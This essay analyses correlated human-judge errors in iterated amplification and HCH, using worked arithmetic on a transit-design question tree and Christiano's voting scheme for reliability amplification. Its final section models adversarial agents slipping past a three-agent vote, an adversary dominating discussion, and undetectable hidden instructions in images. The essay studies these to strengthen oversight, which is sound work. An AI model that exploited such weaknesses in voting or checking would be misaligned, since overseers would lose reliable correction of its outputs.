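# Correlated errors when the same people answer many subquestions in iterated amplification

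## How amplification splits a question among human judges, and what it assumes about them

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training an AI system to answer questions that are too large for one person to answer or even check. A person splits the question into smaller ones, gets answers to those and combines them. A machine-learning model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the person uses the improved model as an assistant on still larger questions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method and reports tests of it on simple puzzles.

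Everything the model learns this way ultimately comes from human answers to small questions. In theory, as many fresh copies of a person as the method needs supply those answers, but a real project has a few people who each answer many questions. One person's misconception can therefore appear in several parts of the same piece of reasoning. Few authors have studied this problem directly, and much of the relevant evidence comes from other settings where the same people judge many items.

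### Splitting, answering, combining, training

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the method with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A model could learn to imitate people's judgements of such designs, but those judgements may be poor, and evidence on how the designs really perform takes ten years to arrive. So a person starts from the top question and writes down smaller ones that would help. Abridged, the resulting question tree looks like this:

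- Which of the two designs is better?
  - How useful is each?
  - What does each cost in total?
    - Construction: what did comparable projects cost, and how does this one differ?
    - Maintenance: what did comparable projects cost to keep running?
  - What could go wrong with each?

A leaf is a question that someone answers without splitting it further, such as the cost of one comparable project. The person answering the construction question reads the answers to its subquestions and writes an estimate. The person answering the cost question then reads that estimate alongside the one for maintenance. The person at the top weighs cost against usefulness and risk, which requires value judgements as well as facts.

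Running the whole tree by hand for every question would be too slow, so Christiano and colleagues train a model, X, to answer subquestions from a human, H. H receives a question, poses a subquestion, reads X's answer, poses another, and after a fixed number of subquestions writes a final answer. At first X answers at random, so it can learn only the simple questions that H can answer alone. Once X can answer those, H can answer slightly larger questions by splitting them, X learns these answers too, and the cycle repeats with larger questions. To save H's time, a second model, H′, learns to predict H's decisions (which subquestion to pose, what to conclude from the answers) and then produces the training data in H's place. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an "exponentially large team of copies of H".

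A small number of human decisions can therefore shape a very large amount of training. The 2018 experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. Between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H were enough for each puzzle, while ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of examples. The questions that amplification is meant for also have no answer key that would reveal a bad decision by H.

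The experiments contain no human error because the researchers replaced H with a hand-written algorithm. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains to general readers that they did this because using an actual human "introduces complications". The models' errors still accumulated with depth. H′ and X together were slightly less accurate on questions one level deeper than X was on the level below, because each correct answer at the higher level requires several correct answers below it. The algorithm also returned a question mark whenever the answers it received were inconsistent or inconclusive, but a consistency check does not catch errors that agree with one another.

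OpenAI's summary explicitly assumes that a person can identify the smaller components of a given piece of a task, and can do very small instances of the task, such as judging whether one line in a log file is suspicious. These assumptions cover what a person can do with a single question, but not how the same person's answers to different questions are related.

### HCH: the same person at every node

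*Factored Cognition*, by the nonprofit research organisation Ought, explains the idealised version of the tree with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can give tasks to 100 fast copies of themselves, each of which also has 15 minutes. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, and so on without limit, the result is HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018; first published January 2016) imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had access to that same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano thought this was the best available way to precisely specify a person's "enlightened judgment", but called it an inaccessible ideal.

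Readers of paulfchristiano's post asked how HCH ever produces an answer, since it never does if Hugh passes every question on unchanged. One commenter, Vaniver, replied that Hugh can answer whatever he is able to and split only what is too complicated, so that the questions shrink until they can be answered and the answers passed back up. Another, Rafael Harth, pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes with two settings: the person h, and the time t that each copy has to think. He added that time has to stop for each copy while it waits for an answer from below. This notation has only one h, so every question in the tree goes to the same person, whatever its subject.

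### Two meanings of independence

Writers on amplification often describe the subquestions, or the copies that answer them, as independent. Ought describes breaking reasoning into "small and mostly independent tasks". Christiano and colleagues write that "an independent copy of X" answers each subquestion. They also left out the part of their neural network that would have let questions in the same batch influence each other.

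Amplification assumes that an answer depends only on the question shown and the answers to its own subquestions, so the judge has no memory of other branches. HCH needs this property because a copy of Hugh must respond to the maintenance question as Hugh would if he were seeing it fresh, even if another copy has just spent an hour on construction. The training procedure needs it too, because H′ works from the questions and answers in one transcript. If H's decision depended on something H had read in a different branch, H′ could not predict it.

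Errors are statistically independent if learning that one answer is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is wrong. Removing memory doesn't make errors independent in this sense. Suppose Hugh believes that public works cost roughly what their planners forecast. In the transit tree, the construction and maintenance branches each send someone to look up comparable projects. Two copies of Hugh who have never communicated will both write down the forecast cost, and if planners tend to be optimistic, both estimates will be too low. Vaniver remarked that copies in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times because it is useful in many places. If Hugh is prone to a fallacy that makes a false lemma look proved, the false lemma will also appear in the tree thousands of times.

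HCH is still well-defined. It specifies what Hugh would conclude, and if Hugh is wrong about forecasts, his conclusion may be wrong too. Independence of errors is a premise only in arguments that the mistakes will cancel out, for instance because several copies vote on each decision, as Christiano has proposed.

### The judge as a function

Some notation keeps the two properties apart. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* treats the human worker as a function that takes a task and returns a solution, and writes

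f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit n)

for a tree in which H works on task x and can hand parts of it to further calls of H, up to n calls in total. With n unbounded, this is HCH. Since people do not give the same answer every time, let H take each question q to a probability distribution over answers, and let every node draw its answer afresh from H(q). Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, make the same assumption in a mathematical model of debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. They represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns 0 or 1 to each query, and every response is an independent random variable.

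For any fixed pair of questions, fresh draws do give independent errors. If H errs with probability p(q) on question q, then two copies facing q₁ and q₂ are both wrong with probability p(q₁)p(q₂). But nobody knows p(q) in advance for a particular question, and some questions are much worse for Hugh than others. Take a question at random from the tree and give it to two copies. They are both wrong with probability E[p(q)²], the average of the squared error rate, and the correlation between their errors is

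ρ = Var(p(q)) / (p̄(1 − p̄)),

where p̄ is the average error rate and Var(p(q)) measures how much the rate varies from question to question. Here ρ runs from 0, when the two errors are independent, to 1, when the copies are always wrong together.

Consider three judges who are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. The first errs at that rate on every question, so p(q) never varies and ρ = 0. The second is always wrong on a tenth of the questions and always right on the rest. That gives ρ = 1, and a second copy's answer adds no information at all. For a third judge, half of the mistakes come from questions that defeat the judge every time and the other half are slips spread evenly over the remaining questions; ρ is then about 0.47. All three are memoryless, and all three use fresh randomness at every call. (The issue does not come up in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model, where human judgement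 itself defines which answers are correct.)

For a real tree, the function needs two more arguments, giving H(q, w, s). Here w is the annotator who answers, and s is that person's state (what they remember, how tired they are, and what they have just been looking at). Ought writes that "Humans are not functional data structures". Nobody can save a person's state and restart from it twice. Ought's workaround is to have different workers handle successive steps of what the theory treats as one judge's work, with notes in a shared workspace in place of memory. This controls s but varies w, and Ought acknowledges that real workers differ in background knowledge, motivation and ability.

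The extra arguments separate four kinds of error. A stable error is one that a given w makes every time a certain kind of question comes up, largely regardless of s. Hugh's trust in forecasts is an example. A carry-over error works through s, when earlier questions change how the same person answers the same question. For example, a two-billion tunnel looks cheap straight after a ten-billion one. A population-wide error is one that nearly every w the project could recruit would make. If most people trust planners' forecasts, replacing Hugh changes little. One-off slips, such as a misread digit, occur at random even when q, w and s stay the same, and they are the only one of the four kinds that is independent from node to node.

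Ought observes that the probability of at least one failed call rises with the number of calls to H, and that reliability therefore has to grow with capability. This is a fair description of slips. The effect of a stable error depends largely on whether the tree contains the kind of question that triggers it. If it does, the mistake may appear in dozens of places at once, but otherwise even a thousand extra calls won't trigger it. Software can also make a slip behave like a stable error. Ought suggests saving labour by storing H's responses and reusing them whenever the same input recurs, which would also repeat any misread digit in a stored response.

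### Copies, one person, or a small pool

Even modest trees take a lot of human work. Two rounds of delegation in Ought's thought experiment take 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 turns of 15 minutes each, or about 2,500 hours. In the comments on paulfchristiano's post, a reader called cousin_it proposed a tree with ten levels, in which each person asks ten queries and thinks for a day, for a total of about 1.1 billion days. Christiano guessed that, with the right person, such a tree might be enough to get from no calculus to general relativity. A trained model can take over most of the work, but the people the project has hired must still do the rest, and each of them will answer many questions.

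The table compares three ways of filling the nodes. A pool is the set of annotators from whom a tree's answers come.

| Kind of error | Memoryless copies of one person | One real person answers everything | Small pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable error | Recurs wherever its kind of question appears | Recurs wherever its kind of question appears | Recurs where that question goes to an annotator who makes the error |
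| Carry-over | Absent | Can link any answer to earlier ones | Links answers by the same annotator |
| Population-wide error | Recurs throughout | Recurs throughout | Recurs throughout |
| One-off slip | Independent | Independent | Independent |

Memoryless copies eliminate carry-over but leave the other three unchanged. One real person does carry memories from one subquestion to the next, and this can also help. Someone who has worked on both the construction and maintenance estimates may notice that they rest on the same doubtful forecasts. Isolated copies can't notice this unless a question higher in the tree brings the two estimates together. Ought raises a similar worry that in large trees, every worker may act sensibly on what they see while failures go unnoticed, because "no one can see the big picture".

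Of the three, only a small pool can break up a stable error, since another annotator may not share Hugh's belief. How much it helps depends on who gets which question. If ten people share the 10,101 tasks equally, each answers about a thousand, and under random assignment any two questions reach the same person roughly one time in ten. If one annotator takes the whole cost branch instead, the same person handles every forecast, and the cost estimate is no safer than it was with Hugh alone. The pool also can't correct a mistake that all ten people make. In a tree of Hugh's copies, such a mistake would look exactly like one peculiar to Hugh, and the project would have to ask other people the same question to tell which it was.

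## A worked example: one question tree answered by three people

The damage from a shared error depends on how the subanswers are combined to answer the parent question. The following tree extends the transit example so that each branch combines its answers differently. Hugh now has two colleagues, Ines and Omar, and the three of them answer all the questions. The tree and its error rates are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

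- Which design is better, the tunnel or the surface line?
  - How far will each design's cost exceed its forecast? (Sixty leaves per design; the parent averages them.)
  - Does the tunnel route cross unstable ground? (All three people answer; the majority decides.)
  - Can the tunnel open before the old bridge closes? (Ten steps, all of which must hold.)

Whoever answers a parent question can also check the answers that come up from below.

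### Averaging many estimates

For each of the 60 leaves in the tunnel's cost branch, one of the three people uses a past project to estimate how far the tunnel will overrun its forecast. Suppose a single estimate is typically wrong by σ = 20 percentage points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so that the variance, or average squared error, is σ². If the errors were independent, the average of the estimates would typically be wrong by σ/√60, or about 2.6 points.

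But Hugh, Ines and Omar each have a lean of their own. Hugh trusts forecasts, so his estimates all tend to come out low. The error in any one estimate is therefore the sum of two parts,

error = a + ε,

where a is the lean of the person answering, the same in all of that person's estimates, and ε is everything peculiar to the leaf, including one-off slips. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors in two estimates by the same person. The lean then has variance ρσ² and the remainder has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

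Now let K people share n estimates equally. The average contains n separate remainders, which contribute (1 − ρ)σ²/n to its variance. It contains only K separate leans, which contribute ρσ²/K. If the leans are independent of one another,

variance of the average = σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ/K].

The effective number of judgments is the number of independent estimates that would give the same variance:

n_eff = n / [1 + ρ(n/K − 1)].

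With n = 60, K = 3 and ρ = 0.1, the denominator is 2.9, so the 60 judgments are equivalent to about 21 independent ones. The typical error of the average rises from 2.6 to 4.4 points. Adding leaves helps very little because it shrinks only the first term of the variance. With 120 leaves, the three people supply the equivalent of 24 independent judgments, and with 600 leaves about 29. The limit is K/ρ = 30, however many leaves they answer. Doubling the number of people helps more, since six people answering the original 60 leaves supply the equivalent of about 32 independent judgments.

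Survey statisticians have long used this formula for interviewers, since one interviewer's manner can push many respondents' answers in the same direction. They call the denominator the interviewer design effect. University of Michigan's *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)* defines it as the effect of having each interviewer carry out several interviews, compared with using a different interviewer for every respondent. Even a small correlation matters when each interviewer has many respondents. *The anchoring method*, an article on estimating interviewer effects, gives typical values of 35 respondents per interviewer and a correlation of 0.03, which together double the variance of a survey average. It also cites average correlations between 0.002 and 0.02 in nine telephone surveys, and about 0.30 for biometric measures. The tree's 0.1 lies between the telephone and biometric figures,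 though annotators give their own answers rather than recording other people's, as interviewers do.

Zins and Burgard (2020), in *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes*, warn that survey planners who mistake interviewer effects for sampling design effects may pay for more interviews when they need more interviewers. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* reports a similar pattern when experts judge how strongly two quantities are correlated. Averaging over more experts generally improved accuracy much more than averaging over several methods used by the same expert.

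Adding people does not always help. The University of Michigan points out that interviewer variance may increase if paying for extra interviewers means cutting training or supervision. In the cost branch, suppose the project hires six people but trains them less, so ρ rises to 0.25. Even if σ stays the same, the 60 leaves are worth only about 18 independent judgments, fewer than the three better-trained people supplied.

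### Errors that the whole pool shares, and errors that subtract away

So far the three leans have been independent of one another. If most people trust planners' forecasts, as Hugh does, they are not. Let γ be the correlation between the errors in two estimates by different people, with γ no larger than ρ. The variance becomes

σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + (ρ − γ)/K + γ].

Adding leaves or people does not reduce the last term. With γ = 0.02, the original 60 judgments are worth about 16 independent ones, and an unlimited pool answering unlimited leaves would be worth 1/γ = 50. *The anchoring method* has a formula of the same form for interviewers who work within a single sampling area, with the area in place of the pool. Such formulas assume that the direction of the shared error varies from one subject to another. If everyone instead always underestimates overruns by ten points, the average is ten points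 too low, however many people contribute.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the case in which every estimate comes from a different expert. They found that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a version of this result in which J experts whose errors all have correlation γ with one another are equivalent to J/[1 + (J − 1)γ] independent experts. It also describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual number of pages, with an average correlation of 0.60 between two people's forecasts. If their errors had been that strongly correlated, the 13 would have been equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters.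 The true figure was probably higher, because the formula uses the correlation between errors, and forecasts also agree when both are right.

Shared errors can also cancel. The top question is which design is better, so the person answering it needs the difference between the two overruns. Suppose that Hugh, Ines and Omar also estimate the surface line's overrun from 60 other projects, 20 each, and that each person's lean is the same for both designs. Hugh's optimism lowers both averages equally and disappears when the parent subtracts one from the other. The variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ)σ²/n, which gives a typical error of 3.5 points. If three different people had estimated the surface line, none of the leans would have cancelled and the typical error would have been 6.2 points. Errors common to the whole pool cancel in the same way. Hugh's optimism would cancel only partly if,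 for example, he were more optimistic about tunnels than about surface lines.

### Three votes on the same question

The ground-stability question has a yes-or-no answer, so the three people vote. Each of them is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong if at least two of them are, and if their errors are independent, this happens with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

A majority vote reduces the error rate from 10 to 2.8 per cent if the three people make errors independently. If they are always wrong together, the second and third votes add nothing and the rate stays at 10 per cent.

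Intermediate cases need a model of how the error rate p varies from question to question. The beta-binomial model draws p for each question from a beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. All three people then err independently at that rate. The average error rate is α/(α + β), and the correlation between two people's errors on the same question is 1/(α + β + 1). An average of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.2 require α = 0.4 and β = 3.6. With these values, a little over half of all questions have error rates below 5 per cent, but about 2.3 per cent have error rates above 50 per cent.

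For a given p, the majority of three is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. The average over all questions is 6.2 per cent, so a modest correlation of 0.2 removes nearly half of the vote's benefit.

People can make correlated errors without talking to one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and stops them from communicating. If the published figures make banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will still be wrong together. The same happens if they all share a mistaken theory, or if bad weather gives them all headaches. Their votes are independent only once we hold such common causes fixed. In the tree, an outdated geological map would affect Hugh, Ines and Omar in the same way.

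### Would more voters help?

The classical case for more voters is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that this probability still approaches 1 when votes are somewhat correlated, provided that the average correlation is small enough. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2016) generalises this to many other ways of combining answers, including the plain average, as long as the average correlation becomes small as the group grows.

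A fixed pool of people answering more and more leaves fails that condition. In the cost branch, about a third of all pairs of estimates come from the same person, so as the number of leaves grows, the average correlation rises slightly towards ρ/K = 1/30 rather than falling towards zero. This value corresponds to the limit of 30 effective judgments.

If a new person casts each vote, the outcome depends on where the correlation comes from. In the beta-binomial model, a huge electorate answers correctly whenever p is below one half and incorrectly whenever it is above. On the ground-stability question, such an electorate would be wrong 2.3 per cent of the time, hardly better than three independent voters. In 1993 Ladha proved a more general result for voters who share a common but random probability of being right, which Pivato interprets as a common source of information. *Condorcet's Jury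 Theorem and the reliability of majority voting* also uses a special case of the beta-binomial distribution to argue that a very large group may still be fallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude from their own theorem that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups.

Even that can fail if the correlation has a different cause. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone. If the leader is exactly as reliable as the voters, the correlation between two votes is π². In the tree, the leader could be an engineering report that people sometimes accept without thinking. A correlation of 0.2 corresponds to π = 0.45. When the report is wrong, each voter is then wrong slightly more than half the time, so a huge electorate is wrong whenever the report is, which is 10 per cent of the time.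 Three voters are wrong only 5.8 per cent of the time. For voters who are right 90 per cent of the time, Karge's formula gives a threshold correlation of about 0.1975, below which a large enough electorate would almost always overrule a mistaken report.

These examples have the same individual error rate and nearly the same correlation, yet they lead to very different recommendations about pool size. The correlation between pairs of votes does not determine how often all three people are wrong together. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, shows this with two ways of filling in the missing information. The first sets all higher-order correlations to zero, and positive correlation then raises the majority's error rate, to 7.1 per cent for three people at ρ = 0.2. In the second, correlation leaves the majority's error rate at 2.8 per cent, but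 whenever the majority is wrong, all three people are wrong. The highest majority error rate compatible with the same individual error rate and correlation is 8.4 per cent, which occurs when the three are never all wrong at once. The 6.2 per cent from the beta-binomial model is therefore one plausible value in a wide range.

### Unanimous votes, lone errors and repeated votes

Correlation also makes agreement less reassuring, so a parent who treats unanimity as strong evidence will be overconfident if the voters share a blind spot. With independent errors, a unanimous vote in the tree is wrong about once in 730 times. In the beta-binomial model at ρ = 0.2, it is wrong about once in 70 times, although the parent sees three matching answers either way. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) makes the same point about people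 who put one question to several AI systems. In its simulations, correlated panels were split less often than independent ones, and unanimously wrong panels could become more common.

Voting works best against a stable error that only one person makes. If Hugh always gets the ground-stability question wrong but Ines and Omar always get it right, they outvote him every time. *More, better or different?* (2024) gives an extreme example, in which two jurors are always right and the third is right only 10 per cent of the time. Their majority is always right, whereas three jurors who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the same average, can reach a wrong majority.

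The benefit disappears if Hugh casts all three votes himself. The correlation that matters is then between his repeated answers to the same question, and for a stable error it is close to 1. Suppose half of Hugh's errors are stable and half are independent slips, as for one of the judges in the previous section. Taking the majority of three answers removes most of the slips but none of the stable errors, so the result is still wrong 5.8 per cent of the time. Asking him a hundred times would only reduce this to 5 per cent.

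### Ten steps that must all be right

The claim that the tunnel can open before the old bridge closes rests on ten steps, including permits, drilling, track and testing. The parent uses a weakest-link rule, accepting a conclusion only if every step beneath it is judged sound. Suppose all ten steps really are sound, and whoever judges each one is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The parent then accepts the claim only if all ten judgments are right.

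With independent errors the probability of this is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. In the other extreme case, where the ten judgments are all right or all wrong together, it is 90 per cent. For the beta-binomial model, let each argument have a single error rate p that applies to all of its steps, so that ρ is now the correlation between judgments of two different steps in the same argument. With ρ = 0.2,

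(3.6/4) × (4.6/5) × (5.6/6) × … × (12.6/13) ≈ 0.57,

so the conclusion gets through 57 per cent of the time.

Correlation helps here because it concentrates the errors in fewer arguments. All three cases average one wrong judgment per argument, and one is enough to block the conclusion. Independent errors are spread widely enough to block about two thirds of the arguments. When errors are correlated, more of them fall in the same argument, where a second or third does no further harm. The same clustering produces Sasahara and colleagues' unanimous panels, but here the parent needs unanimity. If Hugh judges all ten steps and his errors cluster, the branch will be more reliable than if ten strangers judge one step each.

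Correlated errors make judges more likely to accept a sound argument, but also more likely to accept one with several false steps. Suppose an argument contains three false steps, and judges never reject a true step but overlook a false one 10 per cent of the time. They accept the argument only if they overlook all three false steps, which happens 0.1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, 1.1 per cent in the beta-binomial model at ρ = 0.2, and 10 per cent if their errors are fully shared. With only one false step, correlation makes no difference, because there is only one chance to notice it.

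A project might therefore let one person judge a whole argument if the main concern is rejecting good answers, but it would have reason to divide the steps among several people if the concern is accepting persuasive bad arguments.

### A parent who checks the answer below

Votes and averages combine answers given side by side. A tree also has a vertical direction, because whoever answers a parent question sees the child's answer and may notice that it is wrong. Suppose that a leaf answer is wrong 10 per cent of the time and passes through three levels of checking on its way up. Checkers correct every error they notice and never introduce new ones. If each of them misses a share m of the errors that reach them, the share of answers still wrong after three levels is

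0.1 × m³.

If a fresh checker at each of three levels misses 30 per cent of errors, 0.27 per cent of answers are still wrong at the end. But if Hugh checks his own answers at every level, he brings the same belief about forecasts to each check. If he misses 90 per cent of his own errors each time, 7.3 per cent of the answers are still wrong after three levels, 27 times as many as with fresh checkers. A single check by Ines would leave 3 per cent wrong, which is better than three checks by Hugh.

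This calculation depends mainly on the chance that a person misses an error given that he made it, and little on the average error rate of the people involved. Hugh may be excellent at finding other people's mistakes and still be a poor check on his own. A jury theorem has no direct equivalent of this conditional probability, since its voters never see and correct each other's answers. The 30 and 90 per cent figures are assumptions, and how often people repeat their own errors is an empirical question.

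A group of three also can't supply three fresh checkers. If Hugh wrote the answer, only Ines and Omar can see it for the first time. After both have checked, 0.9 per cent of answers are still wrong. The third check has to go to someone who has already made or missed the error. If that person misses it again 90 per cent of the time, 0.81 per cent of answers remain wrong, three times as many as with three fresh checkers. Deep trees therefore run out of fresh checkers quickly unless the pool is large.

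Population-wide errors also limit how far checking can reduce the error rate here. Suppose that fresh checkers still miss 30 per cent of errors at first sight, but that a tenth of all errors are invisible to everyone in the pool. Checkers must then miss about 22 per cent of the other errors. After three levels, 1.1 per cent of answers are wrong instead of 0.27 per cent. Further levels would barely reduce this rate, because nearly all of the remaining errors are invisible to everyone.

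### Where the same person appears

The effect of reusing a person depends on how the parent combines the answers, and on whether that person answers sibling questions, both a parent question and its child, or the same question more than once. The table uses the tree's figures, and the baseline for each comparison is either independent errors or fresh people.

| How the parent uses the answers | Where the same people appear | Effect of shared errors |
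|---|---|---|
| Averages 60 estimates | Sibling leaves | Harmful: worth about 21 independent judgments |
| Subtracts one design's average from the other's | Sibling branches | Helpful: typical error falls from 6.2 to 3.5 points |
| Takes a majority of three votes | Repeats of one question | Harmful: error rate rises from 2.8 to as much as 10 per cent |
| Requires ten sound steps to pass | Sibling steps | Helpful: pass rate rises from 35 to as much as 90 per cent |
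| Checks an answer through three levels | Parent and child | Harmful: remaining errors rise from 0.27 to 7.3 per cent |

Reusing the same person can both help and harm within a single branch. If Hugh writes all ten steps about the tunnel's opening date himself, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.2 between steps, the chance that all ten are right is 57 per cent, as before. If he then checks his own work once and misses 90 per cent of his errors, that chance rises only to 59 per cent. If Ines checks it instead and misses 30 per cent, independently from step to step, it rises to 78 per cent.

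If ten people with independent errors each wrote one step, and a different new person checked each step, all ten steps would be right 74 per cent of the time. This is slightly worse than having Hugh write all ten and Ines check them, and it takes far more people. So for this branch it is reasonable to give the whole argument to one person, provided someone else checks it. The same plan would work poorly for the cost branch, where 60 estimates by Hugh alone are equivalent to fewer than nine independent judgments.

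## Christiano's proposal to vote away errors, and what shared errors do to it

In October 2016 Christiano proposed building a vote into amplification. Three agents would make each decision instead of one, so a single bad agent could not make the answer wrong. He called the general problem reliability amplification, which means using an agent that usually works to build one that works significantly more reliably.

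Splitting a task lowers reliability. Suppose an answer rests on ten decisions, each decision is bad 1 per cent of the time, and one bad decision spoils the answer. The answer is then bad 9.6 per cent of the time. If each of the ten decisions rests on ten smaller ones with the same 1 per cent error rate, the answer is bad 63 per cent of the time. With a third level, it is almost certain to be bad.

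### Three agents and an approval vote

In Christiano's model, a policy is a complete rule for responding to inputs, and a benign policy responds acceptably to all of them. Drawing an agent gives a benign policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. Badness therefore belongs to the draw and not to the question. For a single decision, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw three agents.
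2. Let them talk for a while, after which each proposes an action.
3. Let each agent approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If all three agents are benign, the result is fine. If two or more are adversarial, the vote fails, but this happens with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or 0.03 per cent when ε is 1 per cent. The probability that exactly one is adversarial is nearly 3ε. In that case, picking a proposal at random would select the bad one a third of the time, for an overall failure rate of about ε, which is no better than using a single agent. The vote therefore helps only if the benign agents recognise good proposals better than chance.

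If the bad proposal wins with probability c when only one agent is bad, the overall failure rate is about 3cε + 3ε². It falls to order ε² only if c is practically zero. Christiano described this as the best case, but he thought a reduction by a constant factor was more likely and hoped the factor would be large.

One of Christiano's three reservations about the vote was that good agents may not reach a consensus. Ordinary redundant computation, including the fault-tolerant circuits that John von Neumann studied, can compare results because there is one correct output, but an open-ended question may have many acceptable answers. Suppose 99 of 100 possible answers are good and three good agents each pick one at random. They will usually pick three different answers, and unless they can see that the others' answers are also good, no vote will bring the failure rate below 1 per cent. Inspecting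 the answers may not be enough to tell whether they are good. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk on the limits of making generative models safe, gives the example of an ordinary-looking picture of a cat containing hidden harmful instructions that are provably hard to detect.

The agents must also be of roughly equal ability. There is a chance of about 3ε that at least one of the three is adversarial, so an adversary clever enough to dominate the discussion would make the group less reliable than a single agent. A human annotator who is confident, articulate and mistaken could have the same effect without ill intent. Finally, time spent arguing and criticising leaves each agent less time to think about the decision.

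### Alternating votes with splitting

The vote makes a system more reliable but less capable, while splitting makes it more capable but less reliable. Christiano hoped that alternating them would improve both reliability and capability. He considered success almost guaranteed for a small enough failure rate ε, if the vote reduces ε to order ε² and splitting only multiplies it by a constant. Some fixed number of rounds of splitting will restore the capability lost in the vote. Suppose those rounds multiply the failure rate by 1,000. If the rate starts at one in a million, the vote reduces it to 3 in a trillion and the splitting then raises it to 3 in a billion, still a large improvement. If it starts at 1 per cent, the same cycle raises it to around 30 per cent.

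A reduction by a constant factor can also be enough, but it has to meet a further condition. Let the vote divide the failure rate by R and cost an amount of capability Δ. Let a round of splitting multiply the failure rate by R′ and add capability Δ′. Some mixture of the two improves both if

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

Splitting must add more capability for each unit of reliability it loses than voting gives up for each unit of reliability it gains. Christiano thought this was quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

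### When the three draws fail together

The ε² comes from multiplying the failure probabilities of two agents, which is valid only if they fail independently. The derivation below is new and not Christiano's. It keeps his vote, gives the benign agents perfect recognition (c = 0), and lets ρ be the correlation between the failures of two agents facing the same question. Both are then bad with probability

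ε² + ρε(1 − ε).

As failures become rarer, the ε² term shrinks much faster than the other term, so the sum approaches ρε. Even when ε is very small, if one agent fails, another also fails with probability about ρ.

For three agents, the probability that at least two are bad is three times the probability for a given pair, minus twice the probability that all three are bad. The beta-binomial model from the worked example supplies the last of these, and for small ε the result is

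P(at least two bad) ≈ ε × ρ(3 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

At ρ = 0.1 this is 0.264ε, so the vote improves reliability by a factor of about 3.8.

| One agent's failure rate | After the vote, ρ = 0 | Improvement | After the vote, ρ = 0.1 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.8 per cent | 3.6 times | 4.7 per cent | 2.1 times |
| 1 per cent | 0.03 per cent | 34 times | 0.29 per cent | 3.5 times |
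| 0.1 per cent | 0.0003 per cent | 334 times | 0.027 per cent | 3.8 times |
| 1 in a million | 3 in a trillion | 333,000 times | 0.26 in a million | 3.8 times |

The improvement is limited under any model, though the exact limit depends on the model. For small ε and ρ = 0.1, the improvement is between 3.3 and 10 times for any pattern of failures. Imperfect recognition lowers the improvement further. If a lone bad proposal wins one time in ten, the beta-binomial improvement falls to about 2 times, compared with 3.3 for independent agents.

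This analysis assumes that ρ stays fixed as ε falls, which might not happen in real training. Better instructions that eliminate misread digits but don't change Hugh's trust in forecasts would lower ε and raise ρ. Correcting that trust could lower both.

As in the worked example, the benefit of more voters depends on the source of the correlation. In the beta-binomial model at ρ = 0.1, an unlimited number of voters reduces a single agent's failure rate by a factor of about 280. If instead a tenth of all failures come from questions that every voter gets wrong and the rest are independent slips, the correlation is again about 0.1, but three voters already achieve nearly the maximum improvement, a factor of 10, which even a million voters can't exceed. *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win*, a theoretical and experimental study of voting motivated by computer Go, similarly concludes that a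 team of many instances of a single agent will inevitably keep making a significant number of mistakes, while a diverse team approaches perfection as it grows.

With correlated errors, Christiano's condition for alternating the two steps becomes restrictive. If a round of splitting multiplies the failure rate by ten, a vote with R = 3.8 may reduce capability by at most log 3.8/log 10, or 58 per cent, of what the round adds. With independent agents and a failure rate of one in a million, the limit would be five and a half rounds' worth of capability, and it would grow without bound as ε fell. Correlation also helps in one way, as it did in the ten-step branch about the tunnel's opening date. If the ten decisions in an answer also fail with a correlation of 0.1, splitting multiplies a small failure rate by about seven instead of ten, and the limit rises to 69 per cent.

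The condition also assumes that voting can achieve R repeatedly. In the beta-binomial model, a second round of voting on the same question gives roughly the same improvement as the first. But if a tenth of failures come from questions on which every draw fails, those questions account for almost all the failures that remain after one vote, so a second vote achieves almost nothing.

Christiano mentioned that reinforcement learning might need less voting. In reinforcement learning, a model learns to take actions that earn a high reward, and an overseer's approval can serve as the reward. If the overseer fails 1 per cent of the time, the reward changes by only 0.01, and the model should still avoid very bad actions. This works if the failures are random. But if the overseer is Hugh and the 1 per cent consists of every question about forecasts, the reward for those questions is always wrong,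 and the model learns his mistake.

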